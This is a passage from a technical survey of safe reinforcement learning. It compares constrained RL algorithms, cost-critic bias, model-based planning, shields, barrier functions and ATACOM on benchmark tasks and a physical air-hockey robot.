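Tomilin and colleagues compared four constrained methods during training on the easiest level of CRAX's eight tasks, with ten runs each. P3O had the highest average reward efficiency (the scaled area under the return curve) at 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for its PID version. P3O learned faster than both on five of the eight tasks. FOCOPS was the most efficient of the four on Goal, Push and Reach, but it barely learned on three of the walking tasks.

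P3O, the fastest method on average, was also the least safe during training. It exceeded the cost budget by the most on every task except Circle and the two tasks where no method exceeded it. On Humanoid Velocity, its average overshoot was larger than the budget itself, so a typical training episode had a cost above 50.

A plausible reason is that P3O's penalty starts near zero and grows slowly. Its coefficient begins at 0.01 and rises by 10% with each update while the agent is over the budget, so it takes 49 updates to reach 1. With a cost of 50 per 1,000-step episode, PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier would rise from 0 to 1 in 14 updates. The two coefficients do not have exactly the same effect, but P3O probably trains as if it had no constraint for longer than PPO-Lagrangian does.

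These results include no score for unconstrained PPO, so they show only that, among constrained methods with the same cost budget, one that learns fast can exceed that budget by a lot.

### How a constraint can block exploration

An agent can fail to find a policy that its budget allows. Suppose a robot earns 20 for reaching a goal but must take 5 unsafe steps across a hazard to get there, which a budget of 25 allows. An untrained robot that crosses finds the goal only one time in ten, and its random driving elsewhere has already raised the multiplier to 1. Crossing then earns 2 on average and brings a penalty of 5, so the robot learns to stay away. A robot that could already reliably find the goal would gain 15 from each crossing after the penalty.

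Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, describe the same problem. Heavy penalties for early violations can keep an agent away from risky areas that also offer high reward. Their agent learns a description of how safe each state is and receives it alongside its normal observations, without any weakening of the penalty. They report better task performance and fewer violations during training across several environments. If these results hold, part of the slowdown came from agents avoiding harmless states because they could not tell them from dangerous ones.

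CRAX's tests of different settings also suggest that constrained agents explore too little. On the easiest Push task, the robot has to learn to move a block before it can earn much reward. Averaged over three runs, P3O's final return was 63.3 when its penalty grew by 5% per update, 47.9 at the standard 10% and 28.8 at 30%. Average costs were 26.2, 25.3 and 22.5, so the two slower-growing penalties left the agent slightly over the budget. On the Reach task the fastest-growing penalty did best, but three runs are clearly too few there, since the return at the standard setting was 31.4 in this test and 98.6 in the main comparison, which had ten runs.

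Encouraging random actions raised return without adding much safety cost. Like SAC, the PPO-based methods in CRAX receive a bonus for entropy. When Tomilin and colleagues varied the bonus on the Push task, PPO-Lagrangian earned a return of 4.7 with no bonus, 25.3 with the standard bonus and 70.1 with one four times as large. Its cost stayed between 24.6 and 25.0 throughout. P3O and the PID version improved by similar amounts. A designer who saw only the standard setting might have blamed the constraint for the low return. However, the tests did not include unconstrained PPO, which might also have gained from a larger bonus.

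Looser limits on movement can have a similar benefit. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) loosens the restrictions in ATACOM, a method that uses known constraints to limit a robot's movements. Agents learned faster and ended with better policies on every task, including a simulated game of air hockey. Violations were close to zero with both versions. The looser version had more of them in the first stage of training, but later it had about as many as the stricter version or fewer, because a robot with more freedom to move could learn to leave an unsafe area.

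### How a constraint can shorten the search

A constraint can also reduce the number of states an agent has to learn about. In the relaxed bound, the number of episodes is proportional to the number of states. If an agent knew in advance that 40 of 100 states were forbidden, it would have only 60 left to learn about, and the bound would fall by 40%. Sun and colleagues' early termination saves data in a similar way.

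The saving depends on how the agent learns about the constraint. If it receives only a cost signal, it has to enter a forbidden state to discover that the state is forbidden. Tomilin and colleagues give this as the reason all four methods clearly exceeded the budget while training on the Push and Circle tasks. An agent with built-in knowledge of the constraint can skip this stage, and the section on learning without violations describes such methods.

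The robot hand is an intermediate case. It learned about the cylinder only through the cost signal, but the cylinder led straight to the ball. Its designer already knew what a good approach looks like, so the constraint partly encoded how to do the task. A hazard in a robot's path provides no such information, so the hand's quicker approach is weak evidence that ordinary safety constraints speed up learning.

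### Starting with an easier problem

If a constraint mainly blocks exploration, letting the agent learn the task before it faces the full constraint should help. Tomilin and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on the hardest level of four CRAX tasks. In the curriculum method, they trained each agent on levels 1, 2 and 3 in turn, for a third of the steps each. In the transfer method, described earlier, they used unconstrained PPO for the first half of the steps. Both methods used the same total number of steps as direct training, so a better final policy means that the agent made better use of its data.

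The table shows the outcomes, together with the cost of a PPO agent after full training on the same level. The budget was 25.

| Task, level 3 | PPO's cost | Curriculum | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 192.7 | No gain | No gain |
| Reacher Reach | 105.6 | Better, except for PPO-PID | Over the budget, except for FOCOPS |
| Humanoid Height | 53.8 | Better | No gain |
| Walker Pathway | 36.7 | Better | Better |

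The curriculum helped on three of the four tasks, even though the agents spent only a third of their steps on the target level. On Height and Pathway, where the first level hardly constrains them, the agents could learn to move before the ceiling came down or the hazards moved closer together. This cannot be the whole explanation, because on Reach the budget already binds at level 1 and the curriculum still helped. Level 1 of Reach is also an easier task, with 4 hazards compared with 10 at the hardest level.

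Transfer helped only on Pathway, the task where PPO's cost was closest to the budget. A slightly unsafe policy may need only small corrections, but one that sends a robot arm straight through every hazard may need a mostly new route. Four tasks are too few to establish this as a rule, but they are evidence against the idea that a constraint only hinders learning, since an agent first trained without one can learn behavior that is hard to make safe later.

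## How far do replayed data and learned models reduce interactions and violations?

A safe agent may need a lot of data because of its constraint, but also because on-policy methods such as PPO discard each batch after use. SAC keeps past data in a replay buffer, so it can learn from the same collision many times. This could reduce unsafe steps as well as environment steps. At a cost rate of 0.05, for example, an agent that needs 10 million steps takes 500,000 unsafe steps, while one that needs 1 million takes 50,000. A learned model of the environment could reduce both further, because the agent can test actions in the model before trying them for real.

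Reusing data reduces total violations by less if it raises the cost rate, and simple off-policy methods do tend to exceed their cost limits. Much of the research on off-policy safety tries to explain and correct this.

### Why the estimated cost is too low

An off-policy safe agent relies on a cost critic to estimate each action's cost. Training pushes the policy towards actions with low estimates, which are often the ones whose cost the critic has underestimated. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) traces the violations of off-policy Lagrangian methods to this bias.

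A small example shows its size. Every action in some state has a true future cost of 10, and each estimate is off by 4, upwards or downwards with equal probability. The critic is therefore right on average, but the lowest of its estimates is not:

| Actions to choose from | Chance that the lowest estimate is 6 | Average of the lowest estimate | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10.0 | 10 |
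| 2 | 75% | 8.0 | 10 |
| 4 | 94% | 6.5 | 10 |
| 8 | 99.6% | 6.03 | 10 |

With a limit of 8 and four actions, the chosen action's estimated cost would usually be within the limit, although every action's true cost is over it. An algorithm that sets its multiplier from these estimates would therefore lower the penalty.

The bias can also build up because the critic learns partly from its own predictions. Its training target for an action is the cost of the current step plus the discounted estimate for the next action. If choosing the next action lowers each target by 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the total bias can reach 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10.

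On-policy critics make errors too, but stored data make cost estimates worse in two ways. The buffer contains few examples of actions that only the newest policy takes, so the critic's errors for those actions are larger. The stored states also come from earlier policies, so averaging the critic's predictions over them can understate the current policy's cost. If 90% of the states come from open ground, where the critic predicts a cost of 10, and 10% from a new route past the hazards, where it predicts 60, the average is 15, but an agent that now always takes the new route has a predicted cost of 60. Old data can also overstate the cost if the earlier policies were worse at avoiding hazards than the current one.

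Wu and colleagues point out that errors in cost do more harm than errors in reward. A reward estimate can be far off and still be useful if it puts the actions in the right order, whereas the agent has to compare its cost estimate with a fixed limit. That limit can be a small number. Li and colleagues convert the episode budget $d$ into a limit for a critic that discounts future costs:

$$d_{\text{critic}} = d\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{T(1-\gamma)}$$

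With a budget of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit on the critic's estimate is 2.5. An error of 0.5 in that estimate corresponds to 5 unsafe steps per episode.

To check whether the bias occurs in practice, Wu and colleagues trained SAC with a Lagrangian multiplier on two tasks. During training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared its measured discounted cost with the critic's estimate. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the agent exceeded its cost budget.

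### Planning for the worst outcomes

WCSAC, the version of SAC that limits the CVaR of cost, adds a margin against such errors. Its critic estimates the distribution of future cost, and the penalty applies to the average of the worst outcomes. If an action has a cost of 5 nine times out of ten and 50 otherwise, its average cost is 9.5, but the worst 10% of outcomes average 50, so a moderate underestimate no longer makes the action look safe.

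The margin still depends on the critic. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) explain in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* that WCSAC also adjusts its multiplier using the critic's estimate of the worst outcomes. If the critic underestimates them early in training, the penalty stays too small. Their method, SL-SAC, instead adjusts the multiplier using the measured costs of recent episodes.

They compared the methods on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost budget of 25 and five runs each. The average final cost was within the budget on six tasks for SAC-Lagrangian, nine for WCSAC and all ten for SL-SAC. On Point Goal, WCSAC's caution lowered its reward to 5.5, compared with 15.0 for SAC-Lagrangian, although both methods were within the budget. On the speed-limit task for the four-legged Ant, however, WCSAC had a higher reward than SAC-Lagrangian (2,846 against 1,707) and a lower cost.

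### Finding a safe target before updating the policy

Constrained variational policy optimization (CVPO) changes how the policy uses the critics. Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divide each update into two steps. The algorithm first takes a batch of stored states, samples several actions in each, and calculates how often an improved policy should choose each action:

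$$q(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a)-\lambda Q_c(s,a)}{\eta}\right)$$

Here $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are the estimated future reward and cost. A solver finds $\lambda$ and $\eta$ such that the predicted average cost is within its limit and the target $q$ stays close to the old policy. In the second step, supervised learning trains the policy network to reproduce the probabilities in $q$, again with a limit on how far the policy can change.

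For example, the old policy might take a shortcut half the time and a detour the other half. The shortcut has an estimated return of 10 and a cost of 4, while the detour has a return of 8 and no cost. If $\eta$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0, the target chooses the shortcut 88% of the time, for a predicted cost of 3.5. With a cost limit of 1, the solver would raise $\lambda$ to about 0.775, and the target would choose the shortcut 25% of the time.

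Like CPO, CVPO computes a new multiplier for each update, so the multiplier does not lag behind the cost. Its bound on the worst violation is also loose, like CPO's. But the target's safety depends on how accurately the critic estimates future violations, and Liu and colleagues call improving these estimates an important open problem.

On five tasks with Point and Car robots, with ten runs per method, CVPO stayed closer to the cost limit than SAC, DDPG and TD3 with PID-controlled multipliers. The CVPO paper's best-known claim is that the method reached the same reward as the on-policy methods with 100 to 1,000 times fewer cumulative violations. CVPO also earned about as much reward as unconstrained TRPO.

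Most of that factor probably comes from needing fewer steps, since the on-policy methods took far longer to converge. Once trained, the on-policy methods satisfied the constraint better than the off-policy methods other than CVPO. The ratio was also measured on modified tasks. Li and colleagues report that each simulation step in the CVPO experiments covered 2.5 times as much time as in the original tasks, which speeds up learning. Wu and colleagues, who used the same modification, later confirmed that CVPO needs less data but found it slow to compute because it samples many actions for every state.

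### Adding a margin where data are scarce

Wu and colleagues' own method, conservative augmented Lagrangian (CAL), corrects the cost estimate directly. It trains four to six cost critics from different starting weights and adds a multiple of their disagreement to their average:

$$\hat{Q}_c = \text{mean} + k\cdot\text{standard deviation}$$

In most of the experiments, $k$ was 0.5. If four critics predict 6, 6, 14 and 14, their average is 10 and their standard deviation is 4, so CAL uses 12. If all four predict 10, CAL uses 10. The margin is therefore largest for unfamiliar actions, where the critics tend to disagree, and shrinks as data accumulate. It offers no protection if all the critics make the same error.

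CAL also adds a quadratic penalty like the one described in the section on Lagrangian methods. In effect, the policy update uses the multiplier

$$\tilde{\lambda} = \max\left(0,\;\lambda + c\,(\hat{Q}_c-d_{\text{critic}})\right)$$

where $c$ is usually 10. With $\lambda = 3$ and a limit of 2.5, an estimate of 2.7 raises the multiplier to 5 at once, and an estimate of 2.3 lowers it to 1. This keeps the policy near the limit, so the new data come from the region where accuracy matters most. The critics then agree more, and the agent can use more of its budget.

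Without the margin, CAL had far more violations and never settled within the limit on two of the button tasks. Without the quadratic penalty, its performance oscillated severely, but a very large penalty made reward grow more slowly.

Over six runs per task, CAL outperformed WCSAC, CVPO and SAC with a PID multiplier when data were limited. It also matched the final rewards of on-policy methods trained for 5 million steps, with much less data and fewer violations during training. None of those on-policy methods met the constraint on every task.

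Part of this efficiency comes from heavy reuse of data. CAL made 20 updates per environment step on most tasks, more than the other methods did by default. Wu and colleagues therefore tried 1, 10 and 20 updates per step for the other off-policy methods on two tasks. More updates raised these methods' rewards but did not help them satisfy the constraint; extra replay alone does not correct a biased cost estimate.

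When Li and colleagues ran CAL with costs of 0 or 1, 20 updates per step quickly made it too cautious to earn much reward, so they used only one. They attribute the difference from the original CAL results to the smoother costs in those experiments, such as the robot's actual speed. But Wu and colleagues had also used 20 updates on Safety Gym tasks with sparse costs, so smoother costs cannot be the whole explanation.

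CAL has also been tested outside a simulator, on an advertising platform where it adjusted bids to maximise payments while giving each advertiser an agreed return on investment. The platform collected 204.8 million bidding records from 47,244 advertisers over four weeks and updated the policy only once a week, so a bad policy would stay in use for days. In the last week, CAL brought in more than twice the payments of the next-best method. Its violation rate, meaning how often it missed the agreed return, was 17.3%, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for the other methods.

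### Limiting the cost of exploration

An agent that deliberately tries uncertain actions to collect data can violate constraints even if its critic is accurate. COX-Q, which Li and colleagues published in March 2026, limits the predicted cost of this exploration. It shifts the policy's preferred action in a direction that might bring more reward. If the predicted cost is already over the limit, COX-Q removes any part of the shift that would raise cost or lower reward.

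COX-Q then shortens the shift so that it uses no more than the remaining budget. For example, if the limit is 2.5, the predicted cost is 1.0 and each unit of shift adds 0.5 to the cost, COX-Q moves at most 3 units, even if its trust region allows 6. On most tasks it also reduces the largest allowed shift whenever the measured cost of recent data exceeds the budget. Its critics estimate distributions of return and cost, and on the speed-limit tasks it discards the lowest cost estimates to counter the bias.

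These measures worked well on speed-limit tasks for four robots, with ten runs per method. COX-Q learned faster than the on-policy methods and kept the safety cost during data collection near or below the budget. The other off-policy methods exceeded the budget on at least one robot. However, the paper's main text gives the budget as 5 and its appendix gives it as 25, so it is unclear how strict the test was.

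On five navigation tasks with a cost budget of 10, COX-Q's returns were at least as high as those of the other off-policy methods, but its limit on exploration made little difference. Reward and cost favored opposite directions of exploration in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps. Early in training, the critics underestimated the cost because their data included too few collisions, so the agent exceeded the budget. Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are rare, biased cost estimates are a bigger obstacle than the way the agent explores. On-policy methods stayed within the budget on these tasks, but their returns were much lower.

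The driving experiments described earlier tested COX-Q at a crossing and in overtaking. A third scenario, a T-junction, had similar results. The table shows totals across all three scenarios, each with 512,000 training steps and 2,000 test episodes. Accidents are collisions and departures from the road.

| Method | Accidents in data collection | Accidents in 6,000 tests | Tests that ran out of time |
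|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID (on-policy) | 14,179 | 918 | 0 |
| SACLag | 5,290 | 288 | 2 |
| CAL | 3,958 | 253 | 19 |
| TQC-ORAC | 10,641 | 152 | 985 |
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 138 | 5 |

With the same number of steps, the on-policy method had about three times as many accidents as COX-Q during data collection and almost seven times as many in tests. These ratios are much smaller than the ratios of 100 to 1,000 in Liu and colleagues' paper, partly because this comparison holds the number of steps constant instead of the reward. TQC-ORAC also uses replay but had more than twice as many accidents as COX-Q during data collection, so replay alone does not make that phase safe.

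COX-Q also exceeded its own safety limit. Each accident counted as 10 towards an average limit of 0.01 per episode, which allows one accident in 1,000 episodes. The trained agent had 7 accidents per 1,000 episodes at the crossing, about 10 at the T-junction and more than 50 in overtaking. Li and colleagues attribute part of the overtaking result to the simulator, in which other cars change lanes instantly and without signalling. Each method was trained only once per scenario, so small differences, such as 138 versus 152 accidents, are weak evidence that one method is safer than another.

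### Replay with 500 million steps

The advantage of replay is less clear when data are plentiful. Tomilin and colleagues compared PPO and SAC, each with and without a multiplier, on the easiest levels of four CRAX tasks: Point Goal, Ant Velocity, Humanoid Height and Reacher Reach. Each agent trained for 500 million steps, nearly 1,000 times as many as in one of Li and colleagues' driving scenarios. SAC used each transition 16 times on average.

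Neither family was better on every task. SAC-Lagrangian met the cost budget of 25 on all four tasks. Its reward was much higher than PPO-Lagrangian's on Humanoid Height (4,988 against 2,719) and slightly higher on Reach, but lower on Point Goal and Ant Velocity. On those last two tasks, it stayed further below the budget than necessary, with average costs of only 5.4 and 0.4. Unconstrained SAC exceeded the budget on every task, so the multiplier clearly lowered costs.

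This caution is the opposite of what one would expect from the critic's bias. A plausible reason is that SAC-Lagrangian in CRAX raises its multiplier when the measured episode cost exceeds the budget, so an underestimate by the critic cannot keep the penalty low. The buffer also held only the latest million transitions, or 0.2% of the run, which limited how outdated the data could be.

The result is consistent with the evidence that replay saves data, because it compares policies after a very long run, when a method that learned quickly at the start may have lost its lead. An early lead may also have little practical value in a fast simulator, because SAC processed steps at about a third of PPO's speed. It matters much more for a robot that must collect every step in the real world.

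### Practising in a learned model

Replay reuses only transitions the agent has already experienced. A model-based agent also trains a world model, a network that predicts the next state, reward and cost after an action. The agent can then simulate driving through a hazard, predict the cost and avoid that route without taking another unsafe step in the real environment.

Robust cross-entropy planning, from 2020, is an early safe method of this kind. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) describes it as combining several world models, a separate cost predictor and a planner. Using several models reduces the harm from any one inaccurate model. A cross-entropy planner generates many random action sequences, keeps the best, generates new ones similar to those, and repeats this a few times. The agent takes only the first action of the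 final plan, then plans again.

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) applied such planning to robots that receive only camera images. Its world model compresses each image into a short description and predicts how that description will change. If too few of the simulated plans meet the cost limit, the planner ranks all plans by predicted cost. Otherwise, it discards the plans that exceed the limit and ranks the rest by reward.

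SafeDreamer scales the predicted cost of a short plan up to a full episode to compare it with the budget. For example, one unsafe step in a 15-step plan corresponds to about 67 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode. With a budget of 25, the planner would reject this plan if enough safe alternatives existed.

Planning at every step takes time, so Huang and colleagues also built a version that uses the model only for training. It simulates 15 steps at a time from stored observations and trains an ordinary policy on the results with a Lagrangian method. After 2 million real steps on five image-based tasks, with five runs each, it earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier model-based method, at 94.3% lower cost. Ray and colleagues used 10 million steps to train the Point robot from simpler sensor readings.

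The planning version earned more reward on a task with moving obstacles, perhaps because it could predict their movements as they happened. On a pushing task, the version with a trained policy learned to push the box quickly by wedging the robot's head into a gap in it. The planner had difficulty finding this method, probably because it could examine only a limited number of short plans.

These results do not show that a model reduces violations more than replay does. Huang and colleagues compared SafeDreamer with model-free methods on two tasks with sensor readings, and SafeDreamer had higher rewards and lower costs. But those model-free methods, such as CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, were on-policy, and none used a replay buffer as CVPO does. Neither Li and colleagues nor Tomilin and colleagues compared any model-based methods.

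### When the model is wrong

A planner can exploit errors in its model just as a policy can exploit errors in its critic. If 500 unsafe plans each independently have a 1% chance of looking safe in the model, the chance that at least one looks safe is 99.3%. The planner may choose that plan if the model also predicts a high reward for it. Small errors also add up over a plan. A model that misplaces the robot by 1 centimetre per step in the same direction is 15 centimetres off after 15 steps, so a plan that appears to clear a hazard by 10 centimetres could end inside it.

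Huang and colleagues found that SafeDreamer's ability to reduce cost depended heavily on how its world model learned to reconstruct images and on the size of its internal representation. They infer that safety improves when the model accurately predicts the dangerous parts of the scene. But accurate predictions are not enough. They also tested a planner that used the real simulator as its model and therefore had no model error. It still struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles because it had no estimate of the cost beyond the end of its plan.

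Latyshev and colleagues designed their method, SPOWL, to fall back on a separately trained safe policy when planning looks unreliable. SPOWL first looks for plans whose predicted return and cost are both at least as good as the average for plans the safe policy generates. It then compares the first action of the best plan with the safe policy's own action. For example, if the policy's action has an estimated return of 12 and a cost of 0.4, a planned action with a return of 15 and a cost of 0.3 replaces it. A planned action with a return of 20 and a cost of 0.6 does not, because its cost is higher.

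A plan therefore has to meet a higher standard as the safe policy improves, whereas SafeDreamer's planner uses a fixed cost limit. Latyshev and colleagues report near-zero violations on a range of Safety-Gymnasium tasks and better results than methods that do not switch. However, SPOWL trains the critics that compare the two actions together with the world model, on the same data and the same internal description of the state, so an error that makes a dangerous plan look safe could also let it pass the check.

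Switching also cannot provide information missing from the data. Latyshev and colleagues point out that an agent needs to encounter potentially unsafe states to learn an accurate model of them.

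## Can an agent learn without any violations?

An agent that learns only by trial and error cannot avoid all violations. To avoid them from the start, it needs some knowledge in advance, such as a safe initial policy or an accurate model of how the robot moves.

### Why trial and error is not enough

Suppose a robot finds an unlabelled button. In workshop A, the button opens a shortcut to the goal. In workshop B, it starts a saw next to somebody's hand. The two workshops look and behave identically until the robot presses the button, so the robot learns the same things in both. The probability $p$ that it ever presses the button is therefore also the same:

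$$P(\text{finds the shortcut in A}) = P(\text{starts the saw in B}) = p$$

The robot is certain to be safe in B only if $p = 0$, but then it never finds the shortcut in A. If the designer accepts a 1% chance of an accident in B, the robot can find the shortcut in A at most 1% of the time. A larger network or more practice elsewhere in the workshop does not help, because the robot cannot observe any difference between A and B. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) write in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that any untried action "could lead to paradise or disaster".

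*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a stronger result for agents that eventually behave optimally in every environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent must keep testing everything, because some rare sequence of actions might still lead to more reward. If the environment never lets the agent collect near-maximal reward indefinitely, every conceivable event either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to cause. One such event is the agent's destruction, so the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning it could no longer destroy itself even if it tried. The theorem does not cover an agent that settles for a good policy and stops exploring.

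Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, which makes every mistake recoverable. Resetting a simulator after each episode has the same effect, but a real saw can't be reset this way.

### A safe policy or a mentor

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, assume that the agent knows one policy whose expected cost $c_0$ is below the budget $d$. For problems with a finite number of states and actions, their algorithm then estimates the cost of each action pessimistically:

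$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = \hat{c}(s,a) + (1+HS)\sqrt{\frac{Z}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here $\hat{c}$ is the average cost observed so far, $N$ is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state at that point in the episode, $H$ is the length of an episode, $S$ is the number of states and $Z$ is a logarithmic term. An action the agent has rarely tried therefore gets a very high cost estimate.

The agent uses the known policy until its pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between the true cost $c_0$ and the budget $d$. If the known policy has a cost of 15 and the budget is 25, the midpoint is 20. The agent then chooses the most promising policy among those whose pessimistic cost is within the budget. With a probability as close to 1 as the designer wants, every policy it uses has an expected cost within the budget, and the agent's total shortfall in return grows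 only with the square root of the number of episodes.

This is consistent with the button argument because the budget allows some harm. The agent can occasionally try an unknown action, since even a harmful result would leave the average below 25. With a budget of zero, any harm would exceed the budget, and the guarantee no longer applies.

The guarantee is also far from practical. With 100 states, 4 actions, episodes of 100 steps and a margin of 10 between $c_0$ and $d$, the agent would stay on its starting policy for about two trillion episodes under the formula above.

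If the agent knows the cost of a strictly safe policy but not the policy itself, Liu, Zhou and colleagues can guarantee only that the total violation stays below a constant, however long training lasts. This total is the weak sum from the section on measurement, so episodes under the cost limit can offset episodes over it.

A mentor can also supply the missing knowledge. In the setting studied by Plaut and colleagues, the agent can ask a mentor what to do. Without further assumptions, an agent that asks less and less often is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that an action the mentor approved in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, and that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. As the number of decisions grows, the share on which the agent asks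 for help then falls to zero. Its extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's also falls to zero, though it still inherits any risk the mentor takes.

### Shields

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) describes a method that automatically turns rules into a shield that blocks unsafe actions. The rules are written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the robot never enters the lift while the door is closing". Agents with a shield learned better than agents without one, but the method needs some prior model of the system to work out which actions break the rules.

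A shield has to check more than the next step. A car speeding toward a wall may not hit it in the next tenth of a second whatever it does, but it may have to brake now to avoid hitting it later. A good shield therefore permits an action only if the agent will still have a safe way to continue afterwards.

If the agent has only a few possible actions, the shield can check each one and remove those that are unsafe. Continuous controls allow infinitely many actions, so the shield can't check them all. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual alternatives: replacing an unsafe action with a fixed safe one, drawing new actions until one is safe, or moving to the nearest safe action.

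### A car approaching a wall

Control barrier functions are a common way to find the nearest safe action. The designer chooses a function $h$ of the state that is zero or positive wherever the system is safe. The controller then allows only actions $u$ for which

$$\dot{h}(s,u) \ge -\alpha\,h(s)$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. (The general form allows any suitable increasing function of $h$ on the right.) Far from danger, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all, so a system that starts safe stays safe.

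Suppose a car is $x$ metres from a wall, drives towards it at speed $v$, and can brake at up to $b = 5$ m/s². Its action $u$ is its acceleration. The distance to the wall is a poor choice for $h$, because its rate of change is $-v$, which does not depend on $u$. A better choice is the distance left over after an emergency stop:

$$h = x - \frac{v^2}{2b}, \qquad \dot{h} = -v\left(1+\frac{u}{b}\right) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad u \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v}-1\right)$$

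At 10 m/s the car needs 10 metres to stop. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the limits are:

| Distance to wall | $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | +5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 |
| 14 m | 4 m | −3 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

Suppose the policy outputs an acceleration of +2 when the car is 14 metres from the wall. The filter changes this to −3, the nearest allowed value. After 0.1 seconds, the car is 13.0 metres from the wall, its speed is 9.7 m/s, and $h$ has fallen from 4 to 3.6. If the car had kept accelerating at +2, then in less than 0.3 seconds it would have been too close to the wall to stop in time.

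The filter never requires more than full braking, because $h$ already accounts for the limits of the brakes. For a complex robot, finding an $h$ that accounts for the limits of the motors is much harder. Before learning starts, the designer needs the equations of motion, the location of the danger and a suitable $h$.

### Learned recovery policies

Recovery methods need less prior knowledge but give a weaker assurance of safety. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* describes Recovery RL, which trains one policy for the task and another for getting out of danger. A critic estimates the risk of the task policy's action, and if the risk is too high, the recovery policy acts instead.

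The critic replaces the equations of motion, but it needs examples of danger to learn from. Either someone supplies them or the agent collects them by causing violations. According to the same paper, the recovery policy is often too cautious, and the two policies can work against each other. For example, when the goal is behind a hazard, the task policy drives the robot towards it, the recovery policy backs the robot away, and the robot gets stuck at the boundary.

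### Building safety into the action space

ATACOM changes the meaning of the agent's actions so that, in theory, each one is safe. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, start with a constraint $k(s) \le 0$, such as a minimum distance to a table edge. They add a slack variable $\mu \ge 0$ for the room that is left:

$$k(s) + \mu = 0$$

The states and slack values that satisfy this equation form a surface called the constraint manifold. The agent chooses how to move along the surface, and ATACOM converts that choice into a motor command. ATACOM also corrects for motion the agent did not choose, such as drift or a moving obstacle, and returns the robot to the surface if it has left.

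In the simplest version, a robot directly controls its speed towards or away from a wall at distance $\mu$. If it requests speed $u$, it moves at

$$u_{\text{actual}} = \frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\mu^2}}\,u$$

At 2 metres from the wall, the agent gets 89% of the speed it requests towards the wall. At 10 centimetres it gets only 10%, and at the wall it gets none. Movement parallel to the wall is unaffected. Unlike a typical barrier filter, ATACOM does not have to solve an optimisation problem at every step.

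The formula also slows a robot moving away from the wall. The directional version described earlier removes this limit for actions that lead away from the constraint.

ATACOM requires a differentiable constraint function and a model of the robot's dynamics. The robot must also have at least as many independent controls as constraints that are at their limit at once, and its motors must be powerful enough to carry out a safe action.

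### ATACOM and unconstrained SAC

In July 2026, *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* compared this newer version of ATACOM with unconstrained SAC in simulation. Both used SAC as the learning algorithm, with 15 runs each. In two tasks, a flat arm with three joints had to hit an air-hockey puck into a goal. The agent controlled the arm's velocity in one and its acceleration in the other. In another task, a quadrotor had to follow a target along a figure of eight around a large cylinder. The paper measured safety violations by adding up their depth over each episode.

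ATACOM learned at least as fast as SAC in most cases, reached similar final performance and kept violations close to zero throughout training. SAC's final policy still broke the constraints on the quadrotor task and on the arm task with acceleration control, and it performed somewhat better on both as a result. On the arm task with velocity control, SAC ended with a safe policy without being trained to be safe. The paper concludes that the optimal policy is safe in some tasks and unsafe in others. Where it is safe, the constraint does not bind, and a safety layer matters mainly during learning.

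The paper does not compare ATACOM with SAC on a more realistic air-hockey task with a seven-jointed KUKA arm, because SAC could not learn that task without information about the constraints. ATACOM's advantage there comes partly from having been given the constraints and the robot's dynamics in advance.

### Learning on a physical robot

Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues also let a real KUKA arm learn air hockey. They first trained its policy in simulation, where it scored on 87% of its shots. On the real table, the same policy scored on only 12%, because the puck and the arm did not move quite as they had in the simulator.

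The robot then practised for 3,000 episodes, which took about 24 hours. A second robot put the puck back after each shot. In the first 100 episodes, the policy stayed fixed while the robot collected data to correct its value estimates. Researchers tested the policy every 500 episodes, with 100 shots per test:

| Policy | Shots that scored | Average puck speed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only in simulation | 12% | 0.97 m/s |
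| Conventional planner | 30% | 1.23 m/s |
| After 3,000 real episodes | 71% | 0.97 m/s |

The largest violation in these tests was close to zero. This is the strongest evidence here that a robot can keep learning outside a simulator without serious violations. But the evidence comes from a single training run, the published violations are from the test shots, and the robot already knew how to play when the run started. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues estimate that 3 million steps of training from scratch would have taken more than 100 hours.

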